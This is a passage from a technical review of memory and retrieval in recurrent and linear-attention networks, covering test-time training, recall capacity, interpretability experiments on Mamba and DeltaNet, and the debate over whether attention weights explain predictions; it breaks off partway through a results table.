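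The network reliably learned the teacher's function only when it had about twice as many units as the construction requires. Standard recurrent networks did worse. A single LSTM layer can in principle implement linear attention, but training didn't produce the right weights. LSTMs imitated the teacher about as poorly as gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative that cannot implement linear attention. Multiplication appears to be critical, since replacing the multiplicative gates in another recurrent design with a small ordinary network of the same size made the imitation much worse.

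The imitation task rewards a network for behaving like attention, so it shows only that training can find the mechanism when attention is the target. A second experiment left the mechanism open. Each sequence contained 12 pairs of vectors, x and y, related by a hidden matrix that changed from sequence to sequence. The network then received a new x and had to predict its y. The best solution available to one layer of linear attention is

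prediction = η Σ (xₜ · x_new) yₜ

This formula is one step of gradient descent on the 12 examples. It is also Kohonen's memory read, with each x as a key and each y as a value. The trained recurrent network reached a loss of 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the formula at its best η. The coefficients also matched, at 0.0676 for the formula and about 0.068 learned by the network.

The weights in this read do measure similarity, but the network uses them to blend the stored answers rather than to fetch one. The new x generally matches none of the 12 keys, so the blend is the useful output. Blending would count as interference in a lookup task, but it is the right method for regression.

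Good performance on this task also doesn't imply that a network uses attention. Zucchet and colleagues tested several architectures on matrices with larger entries than those in training, and the GRU did best, although it is the furthest from attention of the designs they compared.

### Recall by another route

Associative recall is closer to a real lookup. Zucchet and colleagues trained their gated network to read eight pairs of symbols, then a key, and name the key's partner. They describe the learned algorithm as similar to linear attention in the main text, but describe it differently in the appendix.

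The network assigned one hidden unit to each possible answer and one number to each possible key. When a pair appeared, the answer's unit stored the key's number. One further unit held the number of the current key. The output gate then computed, for each answer,

score = −(stored number − current number)²

Suppose the keys A, B and C have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and each has appeared with a different answer. For the query B, the keys score −1, 0 and −1, so the network returns the answer that appeared with B. The learned solution needs nine hidden units for eight pairs. The attention construction would need up to 72, according to the formula that Zucchet and colleagues give for attention layers of limited rank.

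This network chooses by similarity to a cue, so it uses content-based addressing, but it never computes a sum of values weighted by key-query products. A variant in which the query multiplies the memory directly came closer to linear attention. It responded to each pair in the right place, but also had an equally large negative response elsewhere. This did no harm because the network only had to pick the highest score. So lookup by content doesn't require attention's formula, and training may produce a method that needs less computation when the task allows one.

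### Layers that train a network as they run

Test-time training is the opposite case. In this family of layers, the memory is a small neural network. For each input, the layer computes a key, a value and a query. It updates the small network's weights with a gradient step that brings the network's output for the key closer to the value, then passes the query through the updated network. The updated weights are the fast weights. Researchers call the update the inner loop to distinguish it from ordinary training, which sets the slow weights.

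If the small network is a single matrix, a squared-error loss gives the delta rule, and a loss equal to the negative dot product of output and value gives the additive rule. Test-time training extends these rules to memories with several layers. Its designers usually describe the inner loop as memorising key-value pairs and the query as retrieving them. *Select-TTT* (2026), a method for making such updates selective, still describes the fast weights as a memory that stores and retrieves context.

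Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue that trained layers don't behave like this. They examined two designs: LaCT, which they tested in a language model and in a model that predicts how a scene looks from a new viewpoint, and ViTTT, an image classifier. Both use the dot-product loss. Four results led them to reject the memory interpretation:

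- Taking more gradient steps per input lowered the inner loss but made the models worse at their tasks.
- Models whose inner loop used gradient ascent, which pushes the output away from the value, did about as well as models that used descent.
- Queries and keys occupied different regions in plots of a trained LaCT model.
- Using the key in place of the query hardly changed performance.

The table gives the scores for the second and fourth results. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for image quality (in decibels) and accuracy.

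| Inner loop | LaCT language model, perplexity | LaCT view prediction, image quality | ViTTT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Query replaced by key | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

How to interpret these scores depends on what the slow weights could learn during training. Liu and colleagues retrained every gradient-ascent model from scratch, so the rest of the network could adapt to the reversed updates. They don't say whether they also retrained the models in which keys replaced queries. They added the extra gradient steps only at run time, to models trained with the usual number.

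### What the linear attention form establishes

Liu and colleagues offer an alternative explanation, based on a theorem about the small network's last layer. Write the network as f(x) = Wφ(x), where W is the last layer and φ stands for all the layers before it. Each gradient step adds an outer product to W, so after many inputs the read is

read = Wₛφ(q) + Σ [φᵢ(kᵢ) · φ(q)] gᵢ

Wₛ is the last layer's starting weights, φᵢ is the earlier layers as they were when item i arrived, and φ is those layers at the time of the read. The vector gᵢ is the change the gradient step makes to the output. With the dot-product loss it is the value times the step size, and with squared error it is a multiple of the remaining error. The formula has the form of linear attention, with φᵢ(kᵢ) as the keys, gᵢ as the values and φ(q) as the query. The formula requires a linear last layer with no bias term. It also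 holds when the inner loop uses momentum, which carries part of each gradient step into later ones.

However, this doesn't give each item an effective attention weight, because changing an item's value alters the gradient steps in the earlier layers, which changes φ and therefore the weights of other items. *ParaTTT* (2026), a method for computing such layers in parallel, likewise writes each update as gated linear attention or Gated DeltaNet, but notes that every gradient step depends on all the steps before it. The keys and values in the formula can therefore only be computed as the inner loop runs.

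LaCT also includes two operations that complicate the sum. It rescales the weights after each update, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge prevents writing the state as a simple sum over the past. It also orthogonalises its gradients, which roughly means giving all their nonzero directions equal strength. Liu and colleagues' derivation orthogonalises each key-value product separately and then adds the results, which generally gives a different matrix from orthogonalising the sum. For two identical products, it gives a matrix twice as large.

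The experiments support the practical side of the argument better than the formula alone does. Liu and colleagues simplified LaCT and ViTTT step by step until only standard linear attention remained. The language model's perplexity rose from 16.43 to 16.80, image quality fell from 25.94 to 25.73 decibels, and ViTTT's accuracy rose from 79.34 to 79.54 percent. Updating only the last layer gave the best language model, with a perplexity of 15.93. The elaborate inner loop therefore added little in these tests, although the last simplification, removing orthogonalisation, raised perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80. *Modular TTT* (2026) compared the components of such layers separately, and its best combination performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet in models of 410 million and 1.45 billion parameters.

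None of this shows whether a layer works as a memory. The theorem applies to any small network that meets its conditions, including one that stores every pair perfectly and returns the right value for every query. The read operation in Kohonen's associative memory is also linear attention, so a layer can be linear attention and still store and retrieve values.

Nor can it show that the layer does. Zucchet and colleagues give a case in which a layer has the form of attention and ignores content altogether. They set the key matrix and the query matrix to zero and leave only constant bias terms, so that every item has the same key and every step has the same query. With a suitable decay, the layer's output is then

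yₜ₊₁ = λ ⊙ yₜ + xₜ₊₁

This is an ordinary fading sum of the inputs, in which each past input's weight depends only on its age and not on its content. A layer that has the form of attention therefore does not necessarily retrieve by similarity. To show that it does, researchers have to examine the trained keys and queries, or change them and measure the effect.

### Do the four results rule out a memory?

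The four results are attempts at such an examination, but each also has an explanation that is compatible with lookup.

With extra gradient steps, the layer writes differently from how it did when the slow weights were trained. Liu and colleagues attribute the worse performance to this mismatch between training and use. The same mismatch would also harm a layer that really worked as a memory. A lower dot-product loss also doesn't mean more accurate storage. If the small network already returns exactly v for the key, its loss is −v·v. Returning 2v would lower the loss to −2v·v, but the answer would be twice as large as it should be.

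In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) responds directly to the gradient-ascent result by proving that, for the dot-product loss, a layer that uses ascent can compute exactly the same outputs as one that uses descent. In the simplest memory, ascent stores −vkᵀ instead of vkᵀ, so a query that matches the key returns −v. If the slow weights after the read multiply that output by −1, the result is v again.

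The proof extends this to small networks with several layers. Reversing the sign of the last layer also reverses the gradients that reach the earlier layers. If the update changes from descent to ascent at the same time, the two reversals cancel, and the earlier layers change exactly as before. This requires that the last layer have no bias and that the step sizes not depend on the sign. One would then expect equal scores after retraining whether or not the layer is a memory. Liu and colleagues also explain the result by saying that the slow weights absorb the sign, so the disagreement is only about whether the result counts against storage.

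Hu also inspected the ViTTT code and found that its ascent option reverses only one of the layer's two branches. The other, a small convolution whose weights also change at run time, still uses descent. The ViTTT score therefore comes from a model that was only partly reversed.

Reversing the updates without retraining has a drastic effect. Hu tested two released language models on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. Both models are built on TTT-Linear, whose memory is a single linear layer. Hu kept the slow weights fixed and changed only the inner loop.

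| Inner loop | Perplexity, 760 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Without the memory's own prediction | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Reversed updates | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

These models clearly depend on what the inner loop writes. But a model could depend just as strongly on a running summary of the text, so the experiment doesn't show that queries fetch particular items. It also doesn't directly refute the LaCT results, because the sign argument doesn't apply to the squared-error loss that TTT-Linear uses. When Hu trained a small classifier with squared error from scratch both ways, it reached 70.4 percent accuracy with ascent and 79.5 percent with descent.

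The delta rule replaces outdated values by subtracting the memory's prediction. The second row of the table shows that removing this subtraction raised perplexity by only about 3 percent. However, the test text wasn't chosen to contain facts that change, and the remaining update still depended on the memory's current state. How well these models revise a stored fact remains untested.

The plots of queries and keys are the weakest of the four results. They come from one LaCT model for view prediction, and Liu and colleagues made them with t-SNE, which arranges vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close but doesn't reliably preserve larger distances. More importantly, a linear read needs the right dot products, which it can get even if queries and keys don't overlap. For example, multiplying the first component of every key by 10 and dividing the first component of every query by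 10 makes the two sets of vectors look very different but leaves every dot product unchanged. A memory with several layers has less of this freedom, because a nonlinearity stands between the key and the stored content. The mismatch is therefore a reason to doubt that such a memory works by lookup, though it doesn't rule lookup out.

The result of replacing queries with keys is harder to explain away. If the replacement was made after training, the original queries contributed almost nothing that the keys could not supply. If the models were retrained, the result is weaker evidence, because one vector can serve as both key and query. For example, the fast-weight network of Ba and colleagues uses its hidden state as key, value and query, and still retrieves the right digit for a letter. When a word is repeated, its new key can be similar to its earlier one, so a read with the new key can find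 the earlier occurrence.

All three tasks also measure average performance. Perplexity averages over every token in a text, and many tokens can be predicted from grammar or the last few words. A layer could lose its ability to look up names, or never have had it, and perplexity might change little in either case.

### When the task demands a lookup

A task that requires retrieval gives clearer evidence. *GradMem* (2026), which introduces another way to write text into a memory by gradient descent, trained TTT-Linear and LaCT on sets of key-value pairs and counted only exact answers as correct. With the fewest pairs, TTT-Linear averaged 97.2 percent and LaCT 95.7 percent. With a much larger set, these averages fell to 38.6 and 62.5 percent. LaCT's results varied widely between training runs, and its best run on the larger set reached 91.6 percent.

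The same two designs can therefore answer correctly from stored pairs, at least when there are few pairs and training rewards nothing else. The architecture permits lookup but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it, so this result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' measurements. It does count against the broader conclusion that test-time training is not a storage-and-retrieval mechanism.

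*SR-TTT*, by contrast, combined test-time training with a separate store for surprising tokens to improve exact recall, but its correction, *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026), withdraws the claim that this worked. The correction warns that some tests supply the right answer's earlier tokens when scoring the later ones, which rewards copying, and that comparing models on different test examples can produce apparent gains.

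Even within one model, layers with the same equations can differ in whether the model's predictions depend on their memory. In *ANCHOR*, William, Li and colleagues (2026) converted Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer transformer, into a hybrid in which each layer combined test-time training with softmax attention over a limited window of recent tokens. They then removed one of the two parts from a single layer at a time and measured how much the model's loss rose on an associative recall test with texts of about 32,000 tokens. Removing window attention had some effect at every depth, but removing test-time training mattered almost only in the first two layers and the last four.

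William and colleagues then switched off the memory updates in groups of layers and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 10.19 to 487.56 with the updates off in those six outer layers, but was 10.01, slightly better than before, with them off in the other 26. Such a large rise on ordinary text may mean that the model lost more than recall, so the single-layer test is better evidence about retrieval. Still, the model did just as well without updates in the 26 inner layers, even though they had the same read and write rules as the outer ones.

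### Where recall happens

Removing a part shows that a network needs it, but not what the part supplied. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) traced how information moved through the networks. State space models are recurrent networks that process a sequence through a fixed-size state, and the paper uses the term broadly enough to include Mamba and DeltaNet. The researchers trained small two-layer models on sequences of 32 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys. In a shorter example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3.

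The researchers use a method called an interchange intervention. They first run the model on a damaged sequence. In the example, they change the first C to a different letter, so the final C has no match and the model usually fails. They then copy the activity at one position, at the input to the second layer, from an undamaged run into the damaged one. If the model now gives the right answer, the information about the key must have passed through that position.

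In a two-step method that researchers call induction, the first layer attaches the key to the value and the second layer does the lookup. If a model works this way, a copy at the value's position, the 3, restores the answer. If the first layer has already retrieved the answer, a copy at the final C restores it. The table shows the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest models.

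| Model | Undamaged | Key damaged | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Damaging the key ruined every model's answers, so all of them relied on its content. The transformer and Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, used induction. But Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena (a model built on long convolutions) had retrieved whatever they could by the end of the first layer. Based and DeltaNet did the lookup in different layers, even though both read from a running matrix of key-value products.

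Retrieval in a single layer also requires something to combine the key and the value first, because they are separate tokens. In Mamba, a short convolution before the recurrent state does this, normally across four positions. When Arora and colleagues reduced the convolution to one position or removed it, Mamba failed to learn the task. It succeeded with two positions, which let the convolution combine each token with the one before.

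They then copied activity from the convolution's output alone. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution carried the key's information past the value to the following key. The convolution therefore forms the association from the order of the tokens, and the recurrent state retrieves it.

The division of work can also change with the task. In a second test, a random grammar generated the sequences, so related symbols could be several positions apart and were no longer linked by a fixed offset. Most architectures used the same method as before, but Mamba could now learn the task without its convolution, using two-step induction like a transformer. Without the convolution, the largest Mamba model gave the right answer an average probability of 93.4 percent. These were small models trained on artificial sequences, and Arora and colleagues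 leave similar tracing of recall in models trained on real text to future work.

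## How much can be read back, and why does recall fail?

A read can fail to return an item because the network never kept it, because later writes overwrote or blurred it, or because the query doesn't match its key. A transformer that keeps every key and value of its context can still fail because of a mismatched query. *State Space Attention* (2026) trained transformers to answer queries about key-value statements hidden in simple stories, with a context of 1,024 characters. When training failed, the models often gave a value that appeared in the text, but the query had no effect on which one. A longer phase of language training fixed most of these cases.

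### How many items fit

A classical Hopfield network of N units can hold about 0.14N random patterns, or about 140 patterns for 1,000 units. When the network is in a stored pattern, the input that keeps each unit in its correct state has size 1, and interference from P stored patterns has a typical size of √(P/N). At the limit, this interference is 0.37 and flips only about 0.4 percent of the units. But each flipped unit reduces the network's overlap with the pattern, which weakens the correct input to all the other units. This process stops after a few errors if the network is below the limit, while above it the errors multiply until little of the pattern remains. Gershman and colleagues call this sudden collapse a memory cliff and note that many memory models have one.

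A matrix memory that reads only once has no such feedback. It can read every stored item without interference only if all the keys are at right angles to one another, and a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions. A d-by-d matrix can therefore hold at most d items without interference.

A better write rule can correct for overlapping keys, but the matrix can still hold at most d independent ones. *Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three keys of length 1 in two dimensions, where k₁ = k₂ + k₃. The first key's value stands for "No" and the other two values stand for "Yes". Because the read is a matrix multiplication, reading with k₁ always returns the sum of the reads with k₂ and k₃. If both of those reads give "Yes", so does the read with k₁. Even with the best possible gates, Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet each get one of the three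 answers wrong. To fix this, *Integral DeltaNet* adds a second matrix that keeps a running average of the main one and can still return the "No" after later writes have removed it from the main matrix.

Language models can tolerate some interference because the right token only has to score highest. Suppose a layer stores n pairs with random keys and values, and its matrices contain S numbers in total. If the right token scores 1, interference gives each wrong token a score with a typical size of √(n/S). With V possible values, the highest wrong score is about √(2 ln V) times that size. It stays below 1 if n is less than roughly S/(2 ln V), which is S/17 when V is 4,096. With d × d matrices, this limit grows with d², whereas the limit for perfect reads grows only with d.

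Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found the same kind of scaling in trained layers. They used multi-query associative recall, a version of the recall test in which several keys reappear at scattered positions in one sequence. With 4,096 possible values, plain linear attention and DeltaNet recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. With four times as many possible values, linear attention recalled one pair for every 36 numbers, a small change consistent with the logarithm in the estimate. Varying the number of trained parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million made little difference when the state stayed the same size. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs grew.

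*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) also reports that recall in gated linear attention improves with state size and that more pairs require a larger state. Plain linear attention solved only the smallest set of pairs in its tests, but was among the best in Lindqvist and Orvieto's. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave every write rule the same short convolutions and normalised keys, which may have made up for plain linear attention's simple additive writes.

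Each recurrent layer in their language models has eight 128-by-128 matrices, or 131,072 numbers in total. At one pair per 36 numbers, a layer should recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers of this size on sequences of about 16,000 tokens containing 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of the pairs and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. Even if each matrix stored different pairs, the eight together could hold only 1,024 keys without interference, so most of the correct answers must have come from reads that contained interference.

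### How much of this room do language models use?

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text. One used softmax attention, and the others used Gated Linear Attention, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention. To find predictions that depend on recall, they looked for pairs of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same text but were too rare for the model to have learned them well in training. The first token of such a pair is a cue for the second. Only 1.7 percent of tokens were the second token of such a pair.

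The table gives the range of extra loss for the four recurrent models compared with softmax attention. Losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An extra 0.22 nats means the model gives the right token about 20 percent less probability on average.

| Tokens | Extra loss of the recurrent models |
|---|---|
| All tokens that don't complete a repeated rare pair | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Second token of a repeated rare pair | 0.12 to 0.22 |
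| The same, with the first occurrence at least 512 tokens back | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Second mention of a rare token at least 512 tokens back, after a different token | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Second mention of a rare token at least 512 tokens back, after the same token | 0.52 to 0.85 |

The recurrent models perform close to softmax attention on ordinary tokens but fall behind when the text contains an exact cue to something much earlier. All the models predict a repeated token better when the preceding token also repeats, though softmax attention improves more.

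A copying test shows that the size of the state does not limit their recall. The models received a passage twice and had to predict each token of the second copy. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model was right 95.4 percent of the time and DeltaNet 56 percent. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was right about half the time, the same as when it had not seen the passage before. After fine-tuning on copying, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8 percent at that length.

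The fine-tuned model is proof that the state can hold the passage, but not that the original model's state contained it, because fine-tuning changed the slow weights that produce the keys and values as well as those that produce the queries.

### Changing the cue but not the memory

To test whether a model has lost an item or still stores it but fails to retrieve it, a researcher can keep the stored content fixed and change the cue. Lindqvist and Orvieto did this with documents from question-answering and data-extraction tests. They replaced every occurrence of the answer in a document with a random phrase, so that the model could not have learned it in training. In one document from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check". After the document, they placed either the original question, reworded as an unfinished sentence about who played the Goblin King in *Labyrinth*,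 or the four words just before the answer in the document, "Goblin King (played by".

The table shows how often, in percent, the models produced the substitute. These examples are a selection from the full tests, and the lengths are those listed for the full tests.

| Test | Length in tokens | Softmax, original prompt | Softmax, exact words | Kimi Delta Attention, original prompt | Kimi Delta Attention, exact words |
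|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 309 | 7.0 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 38.8 |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 14.4 | 60.3 |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 11.2 | 25.3 |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 9.0 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 12.1 |
| FDA | 2,271 | 52.0 | 71.2 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

Both prompts come after the document, so the recurrent state is identical when the prompt begins. On TriviaQA, the Kimi model produced the substitute 46 percentage points more often when prompted with the exact words than when asked the question. So in at least 46 percent of the examples, the state held enough information to produce the substitute, even though the model didn't produce it when asked the question.

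The query may not be the only thing that went wrong in those cases. The Kimi model still gave the original answer, such as "David Bowie", in 14.6 percent of the examples. That is about as often as it answered correctly with no document, so these answers probably came from its slow weights. The model may also have retrieved "Syrup Check" and then given it a low probability because it makes no sense as a singer's name. The test shows that the content was available, but not whether the failure occurred during the read or after it.

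With longer documents, the exact words helped the Kimi model much less. On FDA, where the task is to find details in documents about medical devices, they raised the Kimi model's score by one point and the softmax model's by 19. The Kimi model may have lost the answers by the end of the document, or its queries may have missed them even with the exact words, and the scores are compatible with either explanation.

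Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto hid a number in about 4,000 tokens of text and asked a Gated DeltaNet model, which they had trained further to improve recall, to find it. The model gave the complete number in 4 percent of cases when the prompt ended in a colon, and in 88 percent when it ended with the words that preceded the number in the text. When they supplied the correct earlier tokens of the answer at each step, so that one mistake could not cause others, the model predicted 88 percent of the tokens correctly even with the colon.

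### When the memory never kept the item

Other experiments suggest that recall fails because of storage. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying test for single layers, DeltaNet reproduced 90.4 percent of 4,096 random tokens, while Kimi Delta Attention, with a state of the same size, reproduced 48.5 percent. In the trained Kimi layer, the forget gates made 43.7 percent of the key dimensions lose more than half their content at every step, so anything written there disappeared almost immediately. Nearly all the other dimensions kept at least 95.8 percent of their content over the whole passage. Gated DeltaNet, which has a single gate for each matrix, learned to keep its gates almost fully open and scored 88.0 percent.

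Holding Kimi Delta Attention's gates open without retraining didn't recover the missing tokens. Accuracy fell to 0.4 percent, presumably because the rest of the layer had adapted to dimensions that lose their contents. The model would have needed training to use that part of the state. These figures come from one training run for each design.

*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) also traces failed recall to storage, in Mamba. The model read a list of people and their professions, with flagged entries in one version of the task and none in the other. Linear classifiers were used to recover one person's profession from the recurrent state. Mamba answered more accurately in the flagged version, and the classifiers also recovered the profession more reliably and in earlier layers. Because the classifiers use the state directly, without the model's query, they should have done equally well in both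 versions if the query alone were the problem. A linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the matching differences make storage the more likely cause.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) concludes that the recurrent state in hybrid models does not function as an addressable memory when the model answers a question. After the models processed a passage, the researchers kept either the softmax layers' keys and values or the recurrent state, and reset the other before the question. Softmax layers in a hybrid can do the lookups, so training puts little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn them. The conclusion may therefore not apply to models with only recurrent layers.

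### What low-rank states mean for recall

The recurrent states of trained models also tend to concentrate in a few directions. Nazari and Rusch measure this with the effective rank, which they compute from a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions:

effective rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value. A matrix that stretches all d directions equally has an effective rank of d. A matrix with singular values of 10 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.01, although it can store something in both directions.

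A low effective rank makes some items hard to read even when they are present. In the example, a query of length 1 along the weak direction returns a vector of length 1. A query error of 0.1 along the strong direction adds another vector of length 1, so the error in the output is as large as the wanted value. Nazari and Rusch prove that the worst-case amplification is at least 1/√u, where u is the effective rank divided by the largest rank the state could have. In the worst case, a state that uses 4 percent of its possible rank amplifies a query error at least fivefold.

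They also found that they could often remove about half the key and query dimensions of a trained model with only a modest rise in perplexity. Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, give evidence that the removed half of the state still held something of value. They studied a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters and 192 separate state matrices of 256 by 256. Most had an effective rank well below 256, by a slightly different measure, but the ranks varied widely.

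Wan and colleagues compressed the states to a quarter of their size by keeping the directions that the keys used most. Accuracy on a four-choice retrieval test fell from 70.5 to 60.4 percent. When they used Nazari and Rusch's method to remove whole dimensions, compressing the states to the same size, accuracy fell to 33.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Neither version was trained further. The directions that contribute least to a state's overall magnitude can evidently still matter for recall, possibly because a fact mentioned once adds little to a matrix compared with patterns that recur throughout the text.

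Giving more dimensions to the matrices with higher effective rank, rather than dividing the space equally, also raised retrieval accuracy by 14 to 23 points. At the smaller sizes, though, the equal division gave slightly better language modelling, so a compression that looks harmless when judged by perplexity may still damage recall.

### Training a model to recall more

If few tokens in ordinary text require recall, the training signal for learning it is weak. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested two ways to strengthen that signal without changing the architecture or the amount of training. The first copies spans of whole sentences, averaging 64 tokens, to later places in the same training text until the copies make up about 10 percent of the text. The second gives a token up to five times as much weight if the model predicts it much better with the full context than with a window of at most 512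 tokens. The second method depends on what the model can already do, because a distant cue doesn't improve the model's prediction until the model has learned to use it.

Applying both changes for the last fifth of training raised the four recurrent models' average accuracy on the two data-extraction tests from 15.7 to 34.2 percent. Accuracy on the four question-answering tests rose by 5.2 points. Perplexity on ordinary text increased by 2.0, from about 30. A Kimi model trained with both changes from the start reached 48.9 percent on extraction, close to the 52.1 percent of a softmax model with standard training. The changes raised the Kimi model's perplexity by 1.8.

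The training also removed the recurrent models' extra loss on distant rare pairs relative to the standard softmax model. But softmax attention benefits from the same training. A softmax model with both changes scored 65.4 percent on extraction and kept a lead of 0.22 to 0.34 nats on distant rare pairs over recurrent models trained the same way. Better training accounts for part of the original gap, and the rest seems to come from the architecture or from how easily it learns to recall. Much heavier training of this kind does much more harm. Fine-tuning DeltaNet only on copying cut its accuracy at predicting new text from 49.4 to 22.4 percent.

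### Is retrieval the bottleneck?

Gershman and colleagues argue that retrieval limits memory more than storage does. They cite estimates that the human brain can store between 10⁷ and 10¹⁵ bits, while the senses deliver between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ bits over a lifetime. These ranges are too wide to support a firm conclusion, and the behavioural evidence is stronger. In experiments by Shiffrin, people studied a series of word lists and then tried to recall the list before the latest one. Their success depended on the length of that list, not on the length of the latest one. If new words pushed out old ones, a longer latest list would have made recall worse. In another study, people became less likely over time to remember where a word had appeared, but when they did remember, they were as precise as before. Memories lost to amnesia can also return, sometimes after a single reminder.

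Gershman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small image classifier. They first trained it to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After they trained it to tell T-shirts from trousers, its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99 to about 9 percent. As in test-time training, each gradient step added an outer product to a layer's weights, here with the layer's input as the key and the error signal as the value. When they multiplied the keys from the digit training by a constant, the network could classify digits again without retraining.

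The researchers could amplify the digit memories only because they knew which outer products came from the digit training. The trained weights contain only the sum of all the outer products, so the simulation doesn't show that someone without the training history could recover the lost skill.

The language-model results support part of the argument. The states of these models have room for far more than the models recall, and a better cue can bring back content that a question fails to retrieve. But recurrent layers also have storage failures, which may be rare in people. Forget gates erase content, and once they have shrunk an item to almost nothing, a better query cannot restore it. Kimi Delta Attention's short-lived dimensions and Mamba's missing professions are both storage failures, even though neither memory was short of space.

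A failed recall is weak evidence that the content is absent, because an interpreter can try only some of the possible queries. If another cue retrieves the content from the same state, the content was present, provided that the model could not have produced the answer without it. A stricter test for absence is to change the item in the text and compare the resulting states. If everything the model carries forward stays the same, it has kept no information about the item.

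A correct answer can also mislead, because a network may pass information on before it loses the original. The model in *State Space Attention* keeps only selected chunks of a text in memory. In 2.9 percent of the test examples, it had dropped the chunk with the answer but kept another chunk that it had processed while the first was still available. It still answered 63.1 percent of these examples exactly.

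## Do attention weights show what a read used?

Even when a read gives most of its weight to one item, the attention weights do not show that the network's output depended on that item. The output depended on it only if the item's value affected the read and the read affected the output, and the weights don't measure either effect.

### Changing the weights after training

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this conclusion on recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. In most of the experiments, an LSTM read a text in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word. The attention layer took a softmax-weighted average of these states and passed it to a classifier. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions about a passage.

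Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was the change in output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. With a recurrent encoder, the average τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that the recurrent encoder mixes information from different words, so a weight on the state at one word is not a weight on that word alone.

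Next, they kept the hidden states and the classifier fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". The alternative weights highlighted "was", and the network still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. However, changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital records of patients with diabetes, perhaps because a few words in the record nearly decide the diagnosis.

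The arithmetic of a yes-or-no classifier explains much of this freedom. The classifier multiplies the read by a fixed vector θ and turns the result into a probability with a function σ:

output = σ(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ), with sᵢ = θ·hᵢ

Here aᵢ is the attention weight on hidden state hᵢ. Only the weighted average of the scores sᵢ affects the output. If the states at "waste" and "was" have the same score, swapping their weights doesn't change the output. The scores could be equal because the encoder has already carried information from "waste" to the state at "was". In that case the prediction would still depend on the word "waste", even with all the weight on "was".

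### Training a network to use different weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other importance measures but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would compute them. The film reviews averaged 179 words, so a typical search could adjust about 179 weights and had to preserve only one output.

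Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether attention was useful. They trained networks that gave every hidden state the same weight and compared their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) with those of normal networks. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the two news datasets, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records. They dropped both news datasets from later tests, because a task that doesn't need attention cannot show whether attention weights explain anything. They also trained eight normal networks from different random starting points. The weights varied widely between these networks on records of patients without diabetes, so finding different weights there is not surprising.

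They then trained one network per dataset to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. On all four remaining datasets, the new network scored about as well as the original. Its weights differed from the original ones by an average of more than 0.4, on a scale that goes up to 0.69. This confirmed that alternative weights exist even when the network has to compute them itself, although they were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found.

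To test whether the weights were larger for informative words, Wiegreffe and Pinter finally trained a simple network that processed each word without its context and averaged the results using weights from another source. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
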